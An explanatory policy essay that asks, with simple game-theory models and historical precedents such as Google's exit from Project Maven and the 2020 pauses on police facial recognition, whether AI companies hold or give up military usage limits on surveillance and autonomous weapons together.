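# Do AI developers hold or abandon military red lines together? Collective action over usage restrictions

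## What are military red lines, and who can enforce them?

A military red line is a limit an AI developer sets on how armed forces and intelligence agencies may use its model, and which it says it will not give up in negotiations. Developers publish much longer lists of usage restrictions, which forbid uses ranging from fraud to the design of biological weapons, but only a few of these have become red lines. Two matter most in dealings with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War). One concerns mass domestic surveillance, the large-scale collection or analysis of data about a country's own residents without individual suspicion. The other concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

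Few companies are involved. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. It was the first developer to deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Internet Governance Project, a group of policy researchers at Georgia Tech. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, makes Grok. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research body within the military's own university, describes plans to run Grok on both classified and unclassified Pentagon networks. Palantir sells data-analysis software to government agencies, and Claude reached the classified networks through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir.

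In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give up its two red lines, and the government penalised it. Whether that pushes other developers towards similar limits or away from them depends partly on how much a red line can restrict a customer that already has the model.

### Policy, contract and model

A developer can put a limit in its public usage policy, in a contract, or in the model.

The usage policy is the easiest to write and to drop, because the developer drafts it alone and can rewrite it at any time. Ordinary customers accept the policy when they sign up, but a buyer as large as the Pentagon negotiates its own terms, so the policy binds the Pentagon only as far as the contract includes it. Anthropic's policy did bind the Pentagon for a while. Rosen recounts in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, an Oxford University commentary, that the administration accepted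 Anthropic's usage restrictions when it awarded the company a $200 million contract in July 2025.

A contract term is harder to change because both sides have to agree. But the government, unlike most private customers, can usually end a contract for its own convenience, without showing that the supplier did anything wrong. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, directs agencies to end contracts, for convenience or for default, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's policy on military and intelligence AI. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also covers subcontractors, which matters to a developer whose model is part of another firm's product.

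With a model-level safeguard, the developer trains the model to refuse a task or adds a filter that blocks it. Unlike either kind of promise, this doesn't depend on anyone catching a breach afterward. But the safeguard acts on a request, usually without information about its purpose. The Internet Governance Project calls technology a crude instrument for controlling conduct. It cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reason to study pathogens but was hindered by one of Claude's restrictions. The group argues that the Pentagon is reasonably worried that a built-in refusal could stop it from doing something it needs to do.

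### What a developer can see on a classified network

A developer seems able to do very little to enforce a red line once the military has deployed its model. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington that after the Pentagon deploys Claude, the company cannot see how it is used, control it technically or shut it down, as Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*. Anthropic added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. The company had an obvious interest in saying this, because it was answering a charge that it might sabotage military systems. But the government, which had just as obvious an interest in contradicting Anthropic, did not dispute the same point when the company's lawyer made it at an earlier hearing in California, according to S&P Global.

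The government's lawyer said instead that Anthropic might use the next software update to interfere with operations. A developer that cannot change the installed version can still decide what goes into the next one, which gives it leverage, at least in principle. The June 2026 presidential memorandum aims to remove that leverage by requiring agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that personnel rely on. Under such a clause, a developer could still train refusals into a model before delivery, but could not tighten them afterwards without that approval.

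Anthropic's defence also implies that its own red lines are hard to enforce, because a company that cannot see into the network cannot check how the customer uses the model. If an analyst used Claude there for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic would probably find out only if an insider disclosed it. A contract term on a classified network is therefore close to an honour system. It still has some force, since government lawyers read contracts and officials who break one take a legal and political risk. A developer can also negotiate for better monitoring, by keeping the model on cloud servers or by placing its own security-cleared engineers among the users. Rosen notes reports that OpenAI obtained both.

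### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses this because many news reports have claimed the opposite. The governing document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), was in force when the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began.

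That version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after somebody has switched it on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons that a human supervises and can stop also count, as long as they do not need the human to fire. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A specific group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

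The central requirement is that both kinds of weapon let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has deliberately kept the word "appropriate" flexible. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it explained that no single level of judgment fits every context, and that the right level can vary between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one system. Human judgment here means involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, and doesn't require manual control. A commander who sends an armed drone to hunt vehicles in a defined area for an hour could satisfy the directive, given the necessary approvals, even though no person chooses which vehicle it destroys.

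The directive restricts autonomous weapons mainly by requiring those approvals. Before formal development of most autonomous weapons can begin, two under secretaries (for policy, and for research and engineering) and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before the weapon enters service, the vice chairman and the policy under secretary must agree again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They check, among other things, that the weapon stays within set limits of time and area, that it ends the engagement or requests further operator input if it cannot, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Some weapons skip this process, including supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming attack by firing at objects, not people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the entire process in cases of urgent military need.

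People inside the military have also misread the directive. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy*, published by CSIS, quotes a colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who said in 2021 that Pentagon policy required him to keep a human in the decision to fire. CSIS says he was "simply wrong". The misreading matters for the argument over red lines because the Pentagon can approve weapons that fire without a human decision, so a developer that refuses to supply them is forbidding something the directive allows. If the directive did ban them, the developer's refusal would not restrict the Pentagon any further.

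The directive also binds only the Pentagon. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that this leaves out the CIA, which has flown armed drones abroad, as well as law enforcement and border control. The directive also covers little of the work language models are most likely to do. Software that sifts intelligence and suggests targets to an officer is not a weapon, and the directive counts weapons that cue and prioritise targets as semi-autonomous, provided an operator still decides which targets to attack. Rosen observes that armed forces already use AI in this way in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. A red line against fully autonomous weapons would not stop this use either.

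By law, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and tell Congress about waivers. But the safeguards remain internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The June 2026 memorandum ordered it to do so within 90 days, by early September. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether such a short timetable left enough time to study the risks to American troops. In late October, Congress was weighing at least some safeguards of its own, Price (2026) reported for NPR in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*.

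### How a lawful use can cross a red line

Surveillance law contains firmer prohibitions, but they mostly restrict how an agency obtains data, and much less how it uses that data. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The court did not rule on location data that an agency buys.

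Data brokers sell location records collected by phone apps, along with browsing histories and financial data. Suppose a military intelligence agency buys a year of location records for every phone in an American city. The records list device numbers but no names. A model can work out where each phone is kept overnight, match that address to a resident, and attach the person's browsing and spending from other purchased files. Without applying for a warrant or suspecting anyone of anything, the agency ends up with a profile of nearly everyone in the city that shows where they worship, which clinics they visit, and which demonstrations they joined.

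The Internet Governance Project considers this kind of purchase and analysis perfectly legal. Rosen is more guarded and describes gaps in the law, some of them open to competing interpretations. On either view, the agency can at least argue that it may go ahead. People's main protection used to be that no agency had enough analysts to read so many records, but AI removes that obstacle.

If its lawyers are right about the law, the agency can therefore run the whole exercise on the developer's model under a contract that permits any lawful use, but not under one that forbids mass domestic surveillance. This use would be hard for a model-level safeguard to detect, because the model receives a table of device numbers and an instruction to group them by overnight location, as it might from a transport planner studying commuting. The presidential memorandum does not settle the matter, because it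 bars the use of AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and the dispute is over surveillance that the law may well allow.

Courts could in theory set the limits themselves, but secrecy hinders them as it does the developer. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that sought to file an amicus brief (an outsider's submission to the judges) in Anthropic's appeal, cite their experience in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*. In that 2013 case, the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs could not challenge a foreign-intelligence surveillance law because they could not show that the government was going to intercept their communications.

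### The January 2026 memorandum

Until 2026 these questions came up contract by contract. Then, on 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum requiring the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Hegseth directed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to add standard "any lawful use" language to any department contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July.

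According to Defense One (2026), the phrase means that a use of AI need only meet the same legal standard that the Pentagon applies to force in general. The wording also leaves the customer's own lawyers to decide first what is lawful. Because Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, a clause that refers only to law would not by itself hold the Pentagon to the directive, let alone to its 2023 version.

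The Pentagon has a serious case for the clause. Commanders cannot foresee every situation in which they will need a tool, and they do not want a supplier's policy department deciding in the middle of a war whether they can use it. The presidential memorandum appeals to a chain of accountability that runs from elections through civilian leaders to the troops, and voters can indeed remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Rosen accepts a good part of this, arguing that contracts are no substitute for proper rules on military AI, but she also points out that companies began to write their own limits because clear institutional rules were missing. People who think the law already covers cases like the purchased location data well will probably find "any lawful use" more persuasive.

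The memorandum also changed the situation for every other developer. OpenAI, Google and xAI would meet the same standard language in their own Pentagon contracts, on the same timetable, and each could see from the memorandum that its competitors would too. Hegseth's clause did not name Anthropic, and a company could not avoid it by being easier to work with or by selling a different model.

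## Why does one developer's refusal depend on what the others do?

Every large AI developer faced the same choice over the "any lawful use" clause, and what each stood to lose by refusing depended on what the others did. If every developer refuses, the Pentagon must negotiate or do without the best models. If only one refuses, the Pentagon can buy from a competitor, so the developer loses a customer and probably fails to prevent the use it objected to. This is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all cooperated but each has reason not to.

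### Why a shared interest may not be enough

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people or firms with a common interest won't necessarily act together to advance it, as many social scientists had assumed they would, even when every member of the group is rational and would gain. In a large group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and each member enjoys the result whether or not it contributed, so members contribute only if somebody forces them or rewards them separately. In a small group, a firm may keep contributing because it expects the others to stop if it stops, or it may stop in the hope that they will continue. Olson thought theory could not determine which would happen.

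Only a handful of companies can supply the Pentagon with frontier models, which may help them cooperate, but Olson also found that cooperation depends on the group's goal. Firms that lobby for a tax cut welcome any ally and lose little if some stay out. Firms that restrict output to raise prices need almost everyone, because one outsider can expand its sales and take the whole gain. Olson allowed an exception where the outsider's costs rise steeply as it expands. That probably doesn't help AI developers much, since a company that has already trained a model can supply one more customer fairly cheaply. A joint refusal to sell resembles the price agreement, while a joint request to Congress for a law resembles the tax campaign and could succeed with some developers missing.

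Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies when all three worked at OpenAI. They worried mainly that companies racing each other would spend too little on safety, but they also counted the revenue lost by refusing to build certain lucrative systems as a cost of responsible development. Their example was facial recognition that might undermine civil liberties. They also loosened the usual definition of a collective action problem, which requires that cooperation be a bad choice whatever the others do. Under their definition, cooperation only has to look bad given what a company expects the others to do. This covers both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, which call for different remedies.

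### A two-company example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two developers each decide whether to hold their red lines or accept unrestricted use. If both hold, each gets 4. If only one accepts, it wins all the business, worth 10. If both accept, they split the business, 5 each. A developer that accepts loses r through staff departures and damage to its reputation. If either developer accepts, unrestricted use does harm that reduces each one's payoff by 3. A developer that holds alone wins no business and also incurs a government penalty P.

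| Loss from accepting (r) | Both hold | Accept while the rival holds | Hold while the rival accepts | Both accept | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | −3 − P | 0 | Accept, whatever the rival does |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | −3 − P | −2 | Do what the rival does |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | −3 − P | −4 | Hold, until P exceeds 1 |

With r = 2, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accepting, whether its rival holds (5 rather than 4) or accepts (0 rather than −3 or worse). Both therefore accept and get 0, although each would get 4 if both held.

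With r = 4, the companies are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. A company that is confident its rival will hold prefers to hold as well (4 against 3), but one that expects its rival to accept prefers to accept (−2 against −3 or worse). The outcomes where both hold and where both accept are therefore stable. With r = 6, a company holds whatever its rival does if the penalty P is below 1. Once P exceeds 1, holding alone is worse than accepting alongside the rival (−4), and the companies are back in an assurance game.

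In general, a company wants to hold if r is above 3 when its rival holds, and if r is above 5 + P when its rival accepts. The penalty, P, appears only in the second condition. Punishing a lone refuser therefore gives a company no reason to accept when it is sure its rival will hold, but it increases the company's loss if it holds and the rival accepts.

Suppose r = 4 and a company thinks its rival will hold with probability q. Holding is worth 4q − (3 + P)(1 − q) on average, and accepting is worth 3q − 2(1 − q). Holding is better when q > (1 + P)(1 − q), which rearranges to q > (1 + P)/(2 + P). With no penalty, the company must think its rival is more than 50% likely to hold. With P = 5, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86%, even though the company's view of surveillance or autonomous weapons and its preference for a joint refusal haven't changed.

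Once a company is sure that its rival will accept, the harm of 3 also stops affecting its decision, because the harm happens either way. This is the familiar argument that if one company doesn't supply something, another will. In the example, the argument is correct if the rival will in fact accept, but a company can easily persuade itself that the rival will.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely, and each matches something in the example: more confidence in the other side (q), a better outcome from joint cooperation (the 4), a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting the other's cooperation, and a worse outcome when nobody cooperates. The government can raise P, while staff and customers can raise r. Askell and colleagues also point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a stag hunt too, but not the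 reverse. Reassurance is enough for two companies with r = 4 but doesn't help two with r = 2, because each of those would accept even if it were certain the other would refuse.

They add that repetition makes cooperation easier, because companies can punish a betrayal later. With r = 2, a company that betrays its rival gets 5 instead of 4 in that round, but 0 in every later round if the rival never holds again. A company should therefore hold if it values each round at more than a fifth of the one before. This condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that the rounds are alike. A classified contract may last for years, and the winner's model becomes part of other software, so the first round could determine much of what happens in later ones.

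### What recent models of AI races add

Most formal work on competition between AI developers concerns how fast they build more powerful systems, so applying it to military limits requires some care. It does help clarify whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. A company that was certain the others had slowed down would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but would slow down too in an assurance game. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in summer 2026 saying that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this as a prisoner's dilemma, but the employees' complaint fits an assurance game just as well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper about competition between states, cites researchers who use this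 distinction to classify the race as a trust dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, suggest that the answer depends on how dangerous the race is. In their model, two firms choose how quickly to advance, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once either gets ahead of the available safety measures. Among the equilibria they mainly study (patterns that neither firm gains by leaving), only racing is possible when the danger is low, and only restraint when it is high. In between, both are possible, as with r = 4 above. They also find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats gets further ahead before the other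 can respond.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about voluntary restraint. In Gan's model, companies compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe, and a pledge to slow down together would not hold because each would gain by speeding up again. In the main calibration, companies put 11% of their computing power into making models more capable when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. Gan assumed the 50% figure and fitted the model to it, so the rise with the number of companies is more informative than the exact amounts.

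Gan finds that if one company slows a little, its rivals may slow too or may speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each company would be worth without it. In a three-company race, rivals slow when the prize is more than three times that value and speed up when it is less. Rivals with the same principles may therefore either copy a company's restraint or exploit it.

In both models, companies have a strong selfish reason for caution, because a catastrophe would destroy their own business. A military red line mostly protects other people, such as residents whose movements an agency might track or civilians near a target. The harm to the developer itself, the 3 in the example, could be quite small, and then the company would need a larger r before it would hold. A company that lost nothing by accepting and didn't mind the use would face no dilemma, because it would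 get 5 when both accept and only 4 when both hold.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses such a game, called Deadlock, for its single rounds. Before accounting for the risk of disaster, two players who always choose the unsafe option earn 68 each over the whole race, while two who always play safe earn 59 each. Safe play is better for both only when the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%. The paper's finding that players who fall behind turn to unsafe choices suggests that it is worth watching the companies that are behind in military sales. In early 2026 these were Anthropic's competitors, because Claude had reached the classified networks first.

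### Thresholds and common knowledge

With more than two companies, the order and visibility of their decisions start to matter. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, began with a professional ice hockey player who thought it foolish to play without a helmet but didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". Schelling asked how many people must restrain themselves before they are better off than if nobody had, even while the rest carry on. A modest group is enough for some problems, but others depend on how many stay out. If enough ships hunt whales without limit, no number of restrained whalers will benefit. Refusing to supply the Pentagon is close to the whaling case, and possibly worse, because a single good substitute might be enough to defeat the refusal.

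Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, added that people differ in how many others they need to see act first, a number he called their threshold. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person. The two crowds differ by only one person's threshold, but a newspaper would describe a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second.

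The same arithmetic works for four developers. Suppose one will refuse the clause even if no other does, another will refuse if it sees one refusal, and the others need two and three. All four end up refusing. If the second company needs two refusals instead of one, only the first refuses, though the other three companies are as principled as before. Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does. An observer who sees one company refuse and the rest accept can't tell whether the rest were indifferent or one of them was slightly too cautious.

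A coalition can be too small to benefit on its own and still large enough to bring in everyone else. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, call the smallest such group the minimum critical coalition. In the two-company example with r = 4, a company that holds alone is worse off than if both had accepted. But one company visibly committing to hold is enough to bring in the other, which then gets 4 by holding and 3 by accepting. Limits can also break down this way. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, observes that when one lab weakens its safety standards, the others face market incentives to follow.

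Tipping depends on what companies know about each other. Suppose two companies both have r = 4, but each suspects that the other has r = 2. Each expects the other to accept, so both accept. Privately telling one company the truth may not help, because that company must also believe that the other no longer suspects it of having r = 2. They need common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. Askell and colleagues say that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical to starting cooperation. A public statement creates common knowledge more easily than private assurances do.

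But a public statement only helps if others believe it. In the example, even a company that plans to accept wants its rival to hold, since it then wins all the business. It would therefore gain by falsely promising to hold too. Schelling mentions another hockey player, Don Awrey, who announced after a teammate's head injury that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but television viewers in Boston could see that he still wasn't wearing one. A contract for a classified network is harder to check, because outsiders can see a refusal that ends in a public quarrel but may never see the clauses that another company accepted.

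### Why the buyer needs a substitute

The example applies the penalty P only to a company that holds its red lines alone, because punishing a supplier usually hurts the customer too. If the Pentagon excludes one developer while another offers a similar model on acceptable terms, it loses little beyond the cost of switching. If every developer refuses, excluding them all would leave the military without frontier models, so the threat of exclusion becomes much less believable.

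*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes the general point with a model of AI providers and the firms that buy from them. If there is only one provider, a dissatisfied buyer's alternative is to stop using AI. If there are several, it can also change provider, unless switching is too difficult. According to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026), Claude went on processing targets for the US military after the government banned it, because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. Switching can therefore be slow even when another supplier is willing, though a customer can cut off future business long before it has removed the old software.

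Armed forces can also prepare for a supplier's refusal. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) warns that a supplier's policies, updates or withdrawal can limit what a military is able to do, and proposes systems in which one model can replace another. This is sensible for a customer that fears depending on one company, but it also makes each company easier to punish.

### Could scarcity have given developers leverage?

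Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety* called for a joint refusal in February 2026, shortly before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give up its limits. It argued that the scarcity of frontier models creates leverage, "but only if it is exercised collectively". It urged OpenAI and Google to stand with Anthropic, and described the Pentagon's pressure as an attempt to fracture the industry.

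The Just Security article concedes that stepping into Anthropic's place looked rational from a narrow commercial point of view, but argues that this view leaves out too much. Companies that dropped their commitments under pressure would lose credibility the next time they claimed to govern themselves, and they could not check whether the military was using their models lawfully. They might also be blamed for abuses for years, as Facebook was after its role in the ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. In the example's terms, the article argues that r is larger than executives think. That is plausible, but a company that expects the public to forget, or expects every competitor to be equally discredited, can reasonably estimate a lower r.

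Having few suppliers doesn't make any one of them hard to replace, which weakens the claim about scarcity. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) calls AI models "increasingly commodified", with little difference between the best ones. If so, one developer's refusal does the Pentagon little harm unless nearly all the others refuse too. This supports Just Security's insistence on collective action, but it also means that developers could lose their leverage if only a few of them gave in.

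By the time Just Security updated its article, xAI had reportedly signed an agreement allowing the military to use Grok in classified settings without restrictions. The article acknowledged that it might be too late for xAI to join the other developers in refusing. The others' remaining leverage depended on how much worse Grok was for military work and how long it would take to install. If Grok was good enough, a refusal by OpenAI or Google would not prevent the restricted uses, because a rival had already accepted. Refusing would make sense for either company only if the losses from accepting outweighed a share of the business plus any penalty for refusing.

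Joint refusal might also fail because the government has powers that ordinary customers lack. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) discusses two of them. The government could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private production in emergencies, and it was drafting procurement rules that would require AI suppliers to grant irrevocable rights for any lawful government use. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* predicted that a model obtained by compulsion would be months behind the best commercial ones. It recommended that the government cancel the contract and switch providers instead, which again depends on finding a willing provider. The military could also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing consent. A somewhat older model might be good enough for sorting purchased location records.

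The companies could not simply have agreed to refuse, because US antitrust law prohibits group boycotts, as ProMarket notes. Without an agreement, each had to guess within days what the others would do. Just Security was probably right that a united refusal would have been hard to punish, but it would have required at least three competitors to trust one another when a fourth had reportedly signed.

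### How a refusal can change other companies' choices

One developer's refusal can affect the others even if they don't all join it. It may do so in at least four ways, some of which counteract each other.

When one company is punished for refusing, others may be deterred because they revise their estimate of the penalty, P. With r = 4, a company that had expected no penalty needed to be 50% sure that its rival would also refuse. If it now expects a penalty of 5, it needs to be 86% sure. If deterrence is at work, we would expect companies to soften limits they would otherwise have kept, even when they have no prospect of taking over the lost contract.

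When one developer refuses a contract, another takes the business, whether or not the refusal is penalized. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks hours after the government turned against Anthropic. That speed fits a company taking available business better than it fits one acting out of fear of a penalty, though a company may have both motives. Separating them would require knowing whether OpenAI would have signed the same terms if Anthropic had lost the contract and suffered nothing else.

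Other companies may also refuse if refusing turns out to be profitable. Axios notes that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts in the days after Anthropic stood up to the Pentagon. Such a reward offsets the penalty, and in the example with r = 4, a company would hold its red line regardless of what its rival did once the reward exceeded the penalty by more than 1. However, some of the reward may come from being the only company to refuse. Customers who have switched to that company have less reason to switch again when a second one refuses, so the second may gain less than the first.

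Finally, a refusal can set a standard for other companies. Hardly anyone outside the industry asks what a military contract permits until a company refuses to sign one. Journalists, customers and employees then compare every new contract with the terms that company rejected, which raises r for any company that accepts less. OpenAI claimed to have secured all the safety terms that Anthropic had sought and some additional ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. It would have had little reason to say so if it expected nobody to compare its terms with Anthropic's. But a company can also accept wording that sounds equivalent and restricts less, which would let it take the business and avoid much of the loss in reputation.

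## Did earlier limits spread from one company to others?

Technology companies announced limits on military or police use of their products several times before 2026. Each time, competitors could adopt the limit, ignore it or take the business the first company had given up. The main AI developers all relaxed their rules on military use within about thirteen months, starting in January 2024.

### Google leaves Project Maven

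Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, uses AI to identify people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google joined that September through a contractor, ECS Federal, which helped keep Google's role secret. After Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the work in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter against it and nearly a dozen resigned. The Intercept (2018) reported that on 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Google gave up much more than the $9 million executives had told employees the project was worth, because they privately expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

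It was less clear what else Google had given up. Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quotes an email to the petition's signers, according to which Greene had also promised that Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts". The Intercept's sources said the company had not committed to avoiding other military AI work.

Google's AI Principles, published a week later, partly settled the question. Google said it would not design or deploy weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so, or surveillance tools "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Even Maven was arguably outside the ban, since software that labels objects in video has uses other than helping to injure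 people. In October 2018 Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the required government certifications.

Microsoft openly declined to follow. Its president, Brad Smith, argued that month that leaving the military market would reduce the company's chance to influence how the new technology was used, according to Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018). Data Center Dynamics reported that Microsoft began about $30 million of work in 2019 to identify objects in drone and other aerial footage, and that Amazon began similar work worth $20 million in 2020. The Next Web (2019) said Palantir had picked up where Google left off.

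Palantir gained the most. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, Kraus (2026) recounts how Palantir's prototype became the project's main software platform when the company's Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down. Palantir might have made some of that gain anyway. Its platform displayed detections from many sources, whereas Google had worked on the detection itself, and Maven's leaders began working with Palantir on the platform in 2018, before Google's contract ended.

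The military kept access to Google's technology at first. Google told staff in early 2019 that an unnamed company would take over the work and run part of it on ordinary Google cloud servers, according to The Intercept (2019). Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier. Kraus writes that the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms, maintained by another company, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. The company was apparently Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up, and GeekWire describes its role in Maven. Apple came closest to following Google, but it ended the work quietly and put no visible pressure on other companies.

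One member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for delays. He believed that without them, an American drone would not have killed ten Afghan civilians in Kabul in 2021. If he was right, the refusal slowed the military down, but with a result the protesters would not have wanted. However, he had an interest in defending the programme, and Kraus reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. Maven also spread to more than 60 sites during 2018, the year of the protest.

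In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes in which workers, campaigners or affected people made demands of those who build or use AI. They name Maven as a prominent example of a successful protest, but find that success is often partial, reversible or limited in scope. They chose well-documented disputes and stopped when further ones added nothing new, so their work can't show how often protests succeed. One factor they identify is whether a viable alternative exists. This fits Maven well, because Google's employees could change what Google did, but the Pentagon had other suppliers.

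By December 2022 Google was back in a large Pentagon programme, sharing a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). Providing general cloud services did not break Google's 2018 principles, which did not rule out military customers.

### The pledge against lethal autonomous weapons

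On 18 July 2018, six weeks after Google published its principles, the Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed, including Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google.

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. The pledge covers fewer weapons than Google's principles did, because it excludes weapons that a person aims and fires. But it restricts signers' involvement more broadly, since "support" could include supplying a general-purpose model to an army that builds autonomous weapons with it. The pledge provides neither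 a test for this kind of support nor anyone to judge it.

The pledge seems mainly to have gathered signers who already agreed with it, rather than spread a limit to new companies. Most of them gave up very little by signing. University College London and the European Association for AI had no weapons business to lose, and DeepMind's parent company had just ruled out weapons altogether. Clearpath Robotics had more to lose, because it made unmanned vehicles that a customer could plausibly arm, but it had already renounced autonomous weapons on its own in 2014, so it can hardly have been following Google.

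A public list of signatories can still be useful because it creates common knowledge of who holds a view. But a person's signature doesn't bind the company they run or later found. Musk signed five years before he started xAI, which reportedly gave the military unrestricted use of Grok. Google agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose.

### Facial recognition and the police

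In June 2020 three large companies adopted limits on facial recognition within four days. On Monday 8 June, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software, as Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) reported. On Wednesday Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year. On Thursday Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law "grounded in human rights" governed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020).

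IBM's move probably affected the timing of Amazon's and Microsoft's announcements more than their content, since IBM left the market, Amazon paused for a year and Microsoft waited for a law. Floyd's death and the protests put pressure on all three companies at once and might have led each to act alone, and Smith had already been asking for legislation for two years. But the companies are unlikely to have chosen the same week independently. Once IBM had acted, journalists and activists could ask the other two why they had not, and Smith praised both competitors when he announced Microsoft's policy.

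Amazon, Microsoft and IBM gave up little business. CPO Magazine reported that Amazon had one law enforcement customer for Rekognition and Microsoft had none, while IBM had only run a short trial of unfinished software with the New York police. The companies that did depend on police customers kept them. Clearview AI, NEC, Cognitec, Ayonix and iOmniscient all said publicly or told reporters that they would continue working with police, according to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020). More than 600 law enforcement agencies had access to Clearview's database of three billion images. Gartner, a research firm, had counted more than 80 facial recognition vendors, and one of its analysts told CNN that the technology was the smaller companies' "bread and butter".

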